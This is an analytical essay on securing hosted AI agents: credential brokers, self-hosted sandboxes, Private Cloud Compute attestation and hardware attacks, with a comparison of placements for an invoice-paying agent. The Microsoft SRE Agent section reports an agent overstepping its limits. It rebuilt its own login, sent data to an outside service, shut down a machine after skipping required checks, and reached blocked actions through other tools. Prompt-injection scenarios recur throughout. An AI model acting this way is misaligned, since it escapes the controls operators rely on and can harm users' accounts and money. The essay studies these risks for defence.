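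The figures for Railway come from *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The other two accounts come from *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) and *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026). Tricot, Airbyte's chief executive, says about 20% of Cloud customers were involved and believes the attack was part of a wave made possible by autonomous AI agents.

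Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that the attackers were also collecting access tokens for AI services. These tokens are a newer target, and they let a thief run models at someone else's expense. An agent loop always needs such a credential, so a service that hosts agents holds many that can be stolen.

Railway's response shows what a provider can and can't control centrally. Cooper (2026) wrote in *Security Disclosure*, the day after the attack began, that Railway had asked AI companies to revoke all keys that might be at risk. But it told every user to replace every secret stored with Railway, because it couldn't replace them itself. Meanwhile, it had paused all deployments, so users couldn't release new versions of their applications.

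Providers still keep working credentials for many customers in one place, which was the basic weakness in the Drift breach, but the pace of attacks has changed. The Drift intruders spent months inside Salesloft's systems. Railway's engineers noticed their intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit, and the attacker still stole customers' secrets. A few incidents can't establish a trend, but a provider that needs a day to react may now be too slow.

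Some providers have changed what they store, or where. Context AI's remaining product runs in its customers' own environments, and the company says the breach didn't affect it. Airbyte says the same of the data planes that customers of its separate Flex offering can run themselves. In its cloud service, Airbyte has replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions, so a stolen credential works for less time and gives less access. But three minutes were enough to copy Cloudflare's support cases, and an intruder who remains inside the provider's systems can collect the new credentials as they arrive.

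## Managed Agents and the Agents API: splitting the loop, the commands and the credentials

The thieves in the Drift breach took credentials from a provider's store. Thieves can also steal credentials from the machine where a hosted agent runs its code, if the credentials are kept there. Anthropic sells a service called Managed Agents that runs agents for other companies, and OpenAI sells a similar service called the Agents API. Both companies now try to keep credentials off the machine that runs the agent's code. The Agents API opened as a public beta in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026).

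### From one container to three parts

Anthropic first put each agent's loop, session log and execution environment in a single container. This design was simple to build and let the agent edit files directly. But when a container failed, its session was lost. When a container stopped responding, an engineer had to open a shell inside it to find out why, which was rarely acceptable because the container often held a customer's data.

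The arrangement was also insecure because code that Claude wrote ran next to the agent's credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the tokens. An attacker who stole them could then start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

The redesign that Anthropic described on 8 April 2026 runs the three parts separately. The loop calls the execution environment like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If a container dies, the loop reports an error to Claude, which can retry in a new one. If the loop crashes, a new loop reads the session log and continues from the last event.

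Anthropic decided it wasn't enough to keep the single container and give it tokens with narrow permissions, because it would have had to guess what Claude can't do with a limited token. That guess gets less reliable as models improve.

This repair made the service faster, whereas many of the repairs in earlier cases reduced speed or convenience. An agent no longer waits for a container before it starts work, and many sessions never need one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%.

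### One tool call through the credential broker

A credential broker is a service outside the execution environment that holds credentials and adds them to approved requests. In Managed Agents, a vault and a proxy do this job together. Suppose a company connects its agent to a mail service through MCP, the plug-in standard. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the company stores each user's token in a vault and names the vault when it starts a session. The agent then reads the invoice email like this:

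1. Claude asks to use the mail tool. The request contains no credential.
2. The request goes to the proxy with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy fetches the credential that the vault holds for that mail server's address.
4. The proxy calls the mail service with the credential.
5. The loop receives the email, records it in the session log and includes it in the next prompt.

| Component | Mail credential | Email |
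|---|---|---|
| Model | Never receives it | Reads the full text |
| Agent loop and session log | Never receive it | Hold the full text |
| Execution environment | Never receives it | Holds it only if the agent copies it there |
| Proxy | Uses it for the call | Passes it on |
| Vault | Stores it in encrypted form | Never receives it |
| Mail service | Checks it | Stores the whole mailbox |

According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the vault releases a credential only when it receives a signed request. Someone who copied only the stored data would therefore get nothing usable. But an intruder who controlled the proxy could use many customers' credentials, so the broker has the same basic weakness as Drift's store of tokens.

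Many command-line programs can't use this route because they need a key in an environment variable. For these, the sandbox gets a placeholder, and the broker replaces it with the real key in requests to approved hosts. Claude Code's masking feature does the same.

The replacement fails for some programs. A program that calculates a signature from its key, as many requests to Amazon's cloud require, produces a wrong signature because it has only the placeholder. The broker also changes only outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unprotected.

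This last limit matters for the invoice errand, because signing in to the supplier's website is such an exchange. If the agent's browser ran in the sandbox, the broker could hide the password but not the session cookie that the site returns.

### A separate method for Git

Coding agents also need to download and upload code with Git. In April, Anthropic said its service used the repository's access token to copy the code while setting up the sandbox, and built the token into Git's link to the remote repository. Claude could then exchange code with GitHub without handling the token.

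Code in the sandbox could still have read the token if it was part of the link, because Git normally keeps such links in an ordinary settings file. *Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers, describes a stricter method in which the token never enters the container. A proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to each request after the request has left the container.

The agent can copy the code if its token has read access, but it needs write access to upload changes. To open a pull request, which asks a project's owners to accept changes, the agent also needs GitHub's MCP connection. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* shows that the agent's definition contains that connection's address but not its token.

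### Running the commands on the customer's machines

Separating the parts lets customers run some of them themselves. Since May 2026, Anthropic has let customers supply the execution environment. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a worker, a program on the customer's machine that collects sessions from a queue at Anthropic. Claude still runs at Anthropic and requests tool calls, which the worker carries out locally before sending back the results. The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the customer's network doesn't have to accept incoming connections from Anthropic.

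This lets the company see agent traffic that it can't see on a fully hosted service. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker. If a hijacked agent ran a command in a self-hosted sandbox to send data out, the data would pass through the company's own network, where a firewall could block it.

The customer also takes on more work. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting outgoing traffic, securing the sandbox, separating users and protecting the worker's key. Anthropic may notice unusual use of the key, but it can't know that someone has stolen it. If the customer wants placeholders, it has to run its own proxy, though some sandbox companies provide one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a firewall from Vercel that adds credentials to outgoing requests.

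OpenAI calls its three settings for where commands run `none`, `openai_hosted` and `self_hosted`. Even with `none`, the customer's application can run specific functions for the agent. With `self_hosted`, the customer runs a program called the executor on its own machine. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that the executor connects out to OpenAI, receives commands and returns their results. The agent's code can read the executor's key, but can use it only to connect environments.

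OpenAI also has vaults, but their placeholders work only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts. For other environments, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that customers route requests through their own broker where possible. A company that hosts its own sandbox for more control may therefore start with less credential protection than the standard product offers.

Anthropic now lets some customers run the loop too. In a private beta announced on 12 November 2026, they run the whole service in their own cloud or data centre (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). This includes the credentials and the session history, according to Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). Cornelißen's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) adds that customers can choose a model from another provider.

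| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Who runs the commands | What still reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | The whole session, including files in the sandbox |
| Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Customer | Tool inputs and results, the transcript, and the agent's stored skills and memories |
| Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Customer | Customer | Prompts, which go to whoever hosts the model |
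| Agents API, `none` | OpenAI | No commands | Prompts, and the results of functions and plug-ins |
| Agents API, `openai_hosted` | OpenAI | OpenAI | The whole session, including files in the sandbox |
| Agents API, `self_hosted` | OpenAI | Customer | Prompts, commands and their results |

Anthropic keeps the transcripts of ordinary Managed Agents sessions until the customer deletes them, even with a self-hosted sandbox. Only the fully self-hosted version can qualify for zero data retention, and Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic ouvre l'auto-hébergement de Claude Managed Agents* (2026) notes that this depends on certain conditions.

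For the invoice errand, a user could choose `self_hosted` and run the executor on the laptop that holds the purchase record. The file would stay there, but if the agent opened it, OpenAI would receive the text. The agent could instead run a command that compares the two amounts and returns only "match" or "no match", but the design doesn't require this.

### A vendor's test of its own vault

Few people have published tests of credential brokers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one, run on 27 September 2026. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and ran the tests in their own account.

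In Corvic's design, the agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's address. The researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for an economic data service. They made 16 checks, writing down the expected result of each beforehand.

An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the vault worked and the sandbox was online. The researchers then looked for the credential in 20 environment variables, at 12 common file locations and in the headers that the calling program could read. They also contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, and an unrelated service that requires a login. They did not find the credential in any of these places. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

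The economic data connector failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the security checks.

The tests show that the vault behaved as designed under ordinary use, but they reveal little about how it would withstand a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, a compromised destination, or a host name that starts pointing to a different machine, the trick that defeated the Java applets' home-server rule. They also didn't check how the vault encrypts credentials or keeps customers apart.

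They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but a vendor has little reason to understate how much its product reduces risk.

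### Microsoft's operations agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. Two of its engineers, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe four incidents that changed its design. None involved an attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during an early test. The agent read its own program's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
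- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- It had orders to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut one down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one where this had been safe.

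The first two were possible because the loop, the tools and the agent's code shared a machine. Microsoft therefore moved the agent's code into a separate small virtual machine and left the loop outside it. Outgoing connections from the virtual machine are blocked unless a rule allows them.

Microsoft gives programs in the virtual machine a handle instead of a credential. A proxy exchanges the handle for a short-lived credential, but only once, for the tool call that requested it, and for one operation at one destination. This is stricter than the placeholders at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are restricted by host. OpenAI's proxy would add a GitHub token to a request for any repository the token can access, whereas Microsoft's handle for one repository doesn't work for another.

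The handles don't help with the third incident, because the password was ordinary text in a file the agent was allowed to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

Mehta and Agarwal also report gaps that Microsoft found in its new controls. The agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool, and a plug-in could expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, and it includes no figures on how often the controls fail.

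### Theft and misuse of a credential

A broker doesn't stop an agent from using a valid permission for the wrong action. In the fourth incident, the agent shut down the virtual machine this way, without anyone stealing a credential.

The same could happen in the invoice errand if an injection in the email told the agent to order goods for delivery to a stranger. The agent would send the order to the supplier's site, which is an approved address. The broker would add the user's credential, and the site would receive an order that looks genuine. The broker would have worked correctly, because it was meant to check where the request was going, not whether the user wanted the goods.

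Preventing credential theft is still valuable. The Drift thieves could use copied tokens from their own computers, whereas an attacker who can only mislead an agent has to work through the agent's session. That attacker can reach only the services connected to the session, and the session log records the calls, although a single request is enough to make a payment.

Credentials still need to be cancelled when a broker holds them. OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from its vault neither revokes the token at the outside service nor stops a running session. Anthropic checks its vaults periodically during a session, so a deletion takes effect without a restart.

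### Narrower permissions as a reply

The usual reply is to make each permission so narrow that misuse can do little harm. A permission can cover fewer functions, expire sooner, or allow only a single action.

An agent's access can be limited to fewer functions. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes tokens that give access only to the storage folders named in the agent's settings. A proxy can also add limits that the outside service doesn't offer. In an NVIDIA tutorial, a proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub but blocks it from uploading changes, even if the token would allow it.

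This works well when the task only needs reading. A mail token without permission to send would stop an injection from forwarding the mailbox by email. But the errand ends in a payment, and permission to pay invoices also lets the agent pay a false one. The supplier's site may not offer separate permissions, since an ordinary login usually covers everything a customer can do.

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, although a few minutes can be enough to do damage, as in the Drift breach. It offers little protection against a deceived agent, which can use the broker until its session ends.

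Microsoft's handles come closest to allowing only **a single action**, but something still has to decide which action to allow. If the agent is tricked into requesting the wrong payment, a handle limited to that payment offers no protection.

Single-action permissions therefore need a source of approval that the attacker can't influence. For the errand, a separate program could take the payee and amount from the purchase record and permit only a payment that matches both. An injection in the email couldn't change those values. But the program would also refuse a payment if the price had legitimately changed, and someone would then have to approve it.

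Microsoft hasn't automated this decision yet. Its agent may read freely, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. The company is building a separate check that considers the action, its target and whether the evidence is current, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without human approval. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design.

### What the hosted model still reads

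A broker protects credentials, but the hosted model still receives the invoice, the purchase record and anything else the agent opens. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a hosted model can plan a task without reading the private material.

Their system, PlanTwin, works in four steps:

1. A program on the user's machine turns each file into a short description with fixed fields, such as "document, requirements, recent, medium size". It leaves out names, file paths and text.
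2. The hosted model receives the descriptions and a list of permitted operations, such as comparing two documents. It returns a plan.
3. A local gatekeeper checks each step and runs the approved ones on the real files.
4. The gatekeeper reduces the results to the same kind of description before the model receives them.

The gatekeeper also keeps a disclosure budget for each file, because many details that are harmless alone can identify the file when combined. Once the budget runs out, the gatekeeper refuses to reveal more about that file.

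Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks with four hosted models. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its approved operations matched the expected ones, but did not measure the quality of the finished work.

| Hosted model | Score with full data | Score with PlanTwin | Median time with full data | Median time with PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 66.8 s | 119.6 s |
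| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 | 28.4 s | 63.3 s |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 16.6 s | 56.1 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 | 14.4 s | 45.2 s |

None of the planted secrets reached the hosted models. Compared with giving the model full data, PlanTwin lowered quality by about 4% for Kimi and 17% for Gemini. The paper's summary reports a loss below 2.2%, but that figure compares versions of PlanTwin with and without some of its privacy steps. Much of the extra time came from a small local model that described the files. Simple rules could replace it and take less than a millisecond.

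The alternatives had larger drawbacks. Automatically blacking out personal details and keys gave Kimi a higher score, 0.887, but missed 16.5% of the sensitive items. Planning entirely on the user's machine revealed nothing, but the best local model scored only 0.567. The local models had at most nine billion parameters, so a user with hardware that can run larger ones might get better results.

The descriptions can still reveal which file they came from. In a separate test without the disclosure budget, an attacker who knew what 15 candidate files looked like picked the right one from its description 94.1% of the time. This shows why a budget is needed, but not how well it works. When the researchers cut the budget to a quarter, however, the plan score fell to 0.513.

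For the invoice errand, PlanTwin could give the hosted model only the fact that a recent invoice and a related purchase record exist. The model would request a comparison, and a local program would run it and report whether the amounts agree. The model would never read the supplier's email, so an injection there couldn't reach it directly. The details of paying are harder to keep from the model, because an agent normally has to read the supplier's site to use it. The local software would need a ready-made "pay this invoice" operation, and someone would have to write and maintain one for each supplier's site.

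## Private Cloud Compute: hosting that the user's device can check

PlanTwin hides private files from the hosted model because the user can't see what the provider's machine does with them. Researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that carried a user's data from server to server and did part of a task on each one. Apple and Google now partly solve it by having the user's device check what software a server is running before sending it anything.

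### The malicious-host problem

Suppose a mobile agent visits three airlines' servers to buy the cheapest flight. It carries the highest price its owner will pay, the offers it has collected so far and a key for signing the purchase. Each airline runs the agent on its own machine, so the airline could read the price limit, change a rival's offer or copy the key. This is the malicious-host problem, in which whoever runs the machine can read and alter the program. With Java applets, the concern was instead that the program might harm the host.

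Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, in *A Survey of the Security Issues and the Current Solutions*, thought that protecting an agent from its host seemed to be the hardest security problem of mobile agents. A host can sandbox an untrusted program, but a program can't sandbox the machine that runs it.

### Computing on encrypted functions

In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Sander and Tschudin (1998) proposed using cryptography to keep a travelling program's work private, which most researchers believed only tamper-resistant hardware could do. The owner would encrypt the program so that the host could run it without understanding it.

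Their method worked for polynomials. Suppose the agent's secret function is 3*x* + 5, and the host supplies *x* = 10:

1. The owner encrypts the 3 and the 5. The encryption scheme lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting them.
2. The host multiplies the encrypted 3 by 10 and adds the encrypted 5.
3. The host sends back the result, which the owner decrypts to get 35.

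The host did all the work but never learned the 3, the 5 or the 35.

But few useful programs are polynomials. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out another limit, that only the program's owner may learn the result. But the flight agent has to tell the airline whether it is buying, and an airline that could see this answer could run the agent repeatedly with different fares until it found the price limit. The paper argues that if the host gets any output, the owner has to trust some third party at least a little.

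Cryptographers later developed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation to run on encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for large models. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, puts the overhead of such cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a reply that normally takes five seconds would take between eight minutes and fourteen hours.

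### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. Its servers have to read the user's prompt, so the design tries to guarantee that they use it only to produce the answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request is handled:

1. When a server starts, its hardware refuses to run any code that Apple hasn't signed. It also takes a measurement of the software, a fingerprint that changes if the software does.
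2. Apple publishes the measurement of every release in a public log. It can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection.
3. The user's device receives a short list of available servers. Each provides an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that gives its measurement.
4. The device checks that each server has a valid certificate and that its measurement matches a release in the log. If not, the device won't send it anything.
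5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address from Apple.
6. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The servers have no lasting storage for user data. They encrypt their working disk with random keys and discard the keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. They also have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Apple's staff receive only a fixed set of technical measurements, even during an outage.

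Apple also designed the system to limit what an attacker could read after taking over a server. Only a few servers can read each request, and the system that chooses them doesn't know who sent it. An attacker with one server could therefore read a small share of requests but couldn't pick out a particular person's.

### What outsiders can check

Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of logging it, and offers researchers tools for running it on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has also released some of the source code and pays between $50,000 and $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

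Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple's devices to see whether it follows the published design. It largely did, and the answers they received showed no sign of depending on earlier requests. But they also found some gaps:

- Nobody can rebuild the programs from source code and confirm that they match what Apple ships, so researchers have to study compiled code.
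- Devices use "one-time" tokens to prove that they may use PCC. The same token worked between two and five times.
- The servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code.
- Users can't restrict Apple Intelligence to the models on their device, and the device doesn't tell them when it sends a request to PCC. Summarising an email used PCC, for example, while proofreading ran locally.

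The token faults mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. The skipped check is more worrying because it suggests that the published source code doesn't always show how the servers behave. Apple clarified its documentation in response but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how another researcher used Apple's tools to find a flaw in the servers themselves. The program that prepares a server at startup did not check that files from a downloaded package stayed in the intended folder. The researcher showed that an attacker could place files elsewhere with full privileges and redirect the server's operational data. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, states that an attacker would need a privileged position on the network, and lists the release that fixed it. Apple paid $150,000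 for the report.

Apple's openness let an outsider find the flaw, and Apple could then fix it. But Apple had signed and published the faulty program like any other, so its measurement would have passed the device's checks.

The same checks would accept a program designed to keep data. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed this on a small imitation of PCC that processed photographs. They wrote two programs and put both on the approved list. Both passed every check and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per picture, enough for the researchers to reconstruct a small version of each picture almost perfectly.

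Husain and Nguyen didn't test Apple's servers and don't claim that Apple does this. The two programs had different measurements, so a reviewer who examined the second might have found the hidden code. Their experiment shows that users depend on that review. A phone can check that a program is on the list, but somebody has to read the program to find out what it does, and Apple can publish it as late as 90 days after the phone starts trusting it.

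| Apple's promise | What an outsider can check | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs a published release | The device compares the attestation with the log | Apple certifies only genuine servers |
| The software keeps no data | Researchers can inspect the compiled release | Somebody would notice if it did |
| Staff can't get in | Researchers can look for login and debugging tools | No undiscovered flaw lets them in |
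| Nobody has tampered with the hardware | Auditors examine Apple's procedures | Apple's inspections and its auditors |

The first row matters most, because the other checks are useless if a fake server can pass as a real one. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls the design exceptional but notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The design therefore protects users less against Apple itself than against a thief or a curious employee. For the last row, Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on Apple's controls over setting up PCC servers between May 2025 and April 2026.

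### From Apple's data centres to Google's

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those where a model uses tools. These servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's Titan security chip instead of Apple's own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still approves all the software and keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's and that the companies haven't disclosed which Google regions are involved.

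PCC is also starting to run agents. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a revised table of contents for Apple's security guide. It lists an agent that coordinates tools across several servers, and another that holds longer conversations and keeps limited information between requests. It also lists a way for servers to check each other's attestations on behalf of the user's device. An agent needs all of these features to finish a task with many steps, but they make the system harder to review than one that answers a single question and retains nothing.

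Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs Gemini models on the company's own chips and uses attestation and encryption to connect the user's device. InfoQ (2025) reports that AMD hardware isolates the servers' memory from the host machine. TechInformed adds that an outside auditor validated the initial design.

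The two companies differ most on storage. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory that protects the user's data across devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, explains that it would let assistants continue where they left off when the user changes device. An agent that paid last month's invoice could then remember the supplier's usual price. But an attacker who breaks in could find months of private data, whereas a server that deletes each request holds only the data it is processing.

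### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on such chips, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which a chip runs confidential work.) In each, the attacker attaches a small device to the server to intercept data travelling between the processor and its memory.

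SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the device for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000 to build. The earlier two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD. It can also extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with these keys could run an AI model on an NVIDIA chip with no protection while the attestation still looked valid.

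Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail requires the attacker to have physical access to the server and to compromise the core of its operating system. A data centre's operator can do both, unlike a remote thief.

Intel and AMD replied that they did not design their products to resist physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Their position is understandable, since it is very hard to defend a chip against someone who is holding it. But the malicious host of the 1990s had that kind of physical access. For now, these products protect users much better against a provider's software and remote staff than against the provider itself.

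Apple counts physical attackers among the threats to PCC. For its own servers, it photographs components during manufacturing, fits tamper switches and makes it hard to target a particular user. The reported attacks affect Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products, so they are more relevant to the PCC servers at Google. Apple requires two independent sources of attestation there, which should help unless breaking one also breaks the other. TEE.fail shows that this can happen, because NVIDIA's protection depended on the processor's.

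### AgenTEE: protected parts on the user's own device

The same kind of hardware can protect an agent on a phone or laptop. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent loop, the model and any third-party apps into separate virtual machines that the device's operating system can't read. The parts check each other's attestations before they exchange data. The company that supplies each part also checks it before sending anything valuable, such as the model or an app's credentials.

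In this arrangement, the user's device is the untrusted host. The companies don't trust its operating system, or each other, with their models, instructions and keys. The user benefits too, because malware that takes over the operating system can't copy the supplier's password out of a protected app. But the agent still receives instructions through an ordinary app outside the protected area, so the malware might use that app to tell it to pay.

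AgenTEE relies on a feature of Arm processors that no commercial device had when Abdollahi and colleagues tested it. They used a prototype version on a small, inexpensive circuit board. They built a chatbot and a travel planner, gave each two small models, and measured the median time for nine queries. The comparison was with the same software running as ordinary processes:

| Agent | Model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Slowdown |
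|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT2-Medium | 93.45 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot | Llama-3.2-1B | 277.80 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner | GPT2-Medium | 163.82 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner | Llama-3.2-1B | 462.31 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% |

The paper therefore reports an overhead of less than 5.15%. (It gives 4.08% for the last row of its table, but the times there work out to 4.9%.) The isolation added little time, but the replies took between one and a half and eight minutes because the board was slow and ran the models without a graphics chip. The tests covered only the exchange between the agent and its model, so an agent that constantly passes data to other protected apps might slow down more.

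Abdollahi and colleagues excluded physical attacks, as Intel and AMD do. This gap matters more for the companies than for the user, because the user owns the device and can take it apart.

### Why an attested agent can still obey a malicious page

A measurement covers only the software on the server, which is in place before the user's request arrives. The supplier's email arrives later as data, and its contents partly determine what the model does next.

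Suppose a PCC-style server ran the whole invoice errand. The user's phone would check the server, then send it the request and the purchase record. The server would fetch the email, which contains an injected instruction to order goods for a stranger. If the model followed the instruction, the agent loop would place the order as it was programmed to execute any tool call. The attack would not alter the software, so the server's attestation would be the same before and after.

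Forough and colleagues compare how well trusted hardware protects against different kinds of attacker. It works best against a dishonest operator who controls the server's system software. It offers no defence against an outsider who only writes text for the agent to read, because the harm comes from the meaning of the text. It also stops protecting data once the agent sends it elsewhere, such as to the supplier's website.

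Attestation can still help protect credentials. A credential broker could release a token only to a program with an approved measurement, which would stop a thief from using a copied login on another machine. But a hijacked agent would pass, because it is still the approved program.

Deleting everything after each request would also limit a prompt injection, because the attacker couldn't leave instructions for the next request. An agent with lasting memory loses some of this benefit.

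But keeping data private from the operator also makes an agent's failures harder to detect. OpenAI could have spotted ShadowLeak in its own logs, but Apple has deliberately given up that kind of access to its servers. If an agent there sent the contents of a mailbox to an attacker, Apple's staff would have no general log to search for it. Any check on the agent's actions would have to be part of the published software or take place on the user's device, which could, for example, show the payee and the amount before a payment goes through.

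## One task under five placements

Private Cloud Compute mainly protects users from the people who run the server, while a sandbox on a laptop protects the laptop from the agent. To compare such different protections, suppose the same person runs the invoice errand in five ways:

1. On a laptop without a sandbox. The agent runs under the user's own account, as OpenClaw does by default.
2. On a laptop with a sandbox. The agent's commands can reach only the folder of purchase records and a few approved addresses. A program outside the sandbox holds the credentials.
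3. Fully hosted. A cloud browser stays signed in to the mailbox and the supplier's site, and the user uploads the purchase record.
4. Split. A provider runs the loop in one place and the commands in a separate sandbox, and a credential broker adds the logins to approved requests.
5. Hosted with attestation. The user's phone checks the server's software, then sends it the purchase record and temporary tokens for this errand only.

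The fifth placement is partly hypothetical because PCC is only starting to run agents. In the first two, a provider still hosts the model, as it does for most people who run an agent on a laptop.

### What an attacker could reach

Malware on the user's device can read local files under every arrangement, so the third row lists only what the agent adds.

| Source of harm | Laptop, no sandbox | Laptop, sandbox | Hosted, stored logins | Split, with broker | Hosted, attested |
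|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email or page | Every file and login in the user's account | The shared folder, the mailbox and the supplier account | Uploaded files and every site the browser is signed in to | Uploaded files and the connected accounts, but not the logins themselves | The files and accounts sent for this errand |
| Malicious plug-in | Every file and login in the user's account | The shared folder, or everything if the plug-in runs outside the sandbox | Whatever the cloud computer holds | What the agent sends it, and files in the sandbox | What the agent sends it |
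| Malware on the user's device | The agent's logins and transcripts | The agent's logins and transcripts | Whatever the user's login to the agent can reach | Whatever the user's login to the agent can reach | Whatever the phone can ask the server to do |
| Break-in at the provider | Prompts, including files the agent has read | Prompts, including files the agent has read | Prompts, files and every customer's stored logins | Prompts and files, and the logins if the intruder controls the broker | Requests on the captured server |
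| Insider or legal order | Stored prompts | Stored prompts | Stored prompts, files and logins | Stored prompts and files, and possibly use of the logins | Very little, unless the operator changes the software |

How long the secrets stay within reach, and who might notice a theft, depend more on the placement than on the attacker:

| Placement | How long | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, no sandbox | As long as the files and logins are on the laptop | The user, or security software if there is any |
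| Laptop, sandbox | While the user shares the folder and the session lasts | Whoever monitors the laptop's network traffic |
| Hosted, stored logins | Until each login expires or the user ends it on the website | The provider, and perhaps the website |
| Split, with broker | Until the session ends, or until someone revokes the credential if a thief has copied it | The provider, and a customer who reads the session log |
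| Hosted, attested | One errand, unless the agent keeps a memory | The user, if the phone shows each action |

A hostile email can cause a wrong payment in all five placements, because the agent must always be able to read the email and make payments. The placements differ in what else the agent can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Similarly, a broker that checks only a request's destination doesn't limit what the agent can do at the supplier's site.

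The sandbox column also applies only if the agent can't escape the sandbox. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. An agent that pays invoices has no reason to try to escape unless an injected instruction gives it one.

A break-in at the provider has the widest range of effects, from exposing a few requests on an attested server to giving the attacker access to customers' accounts, as in the Drift breach.

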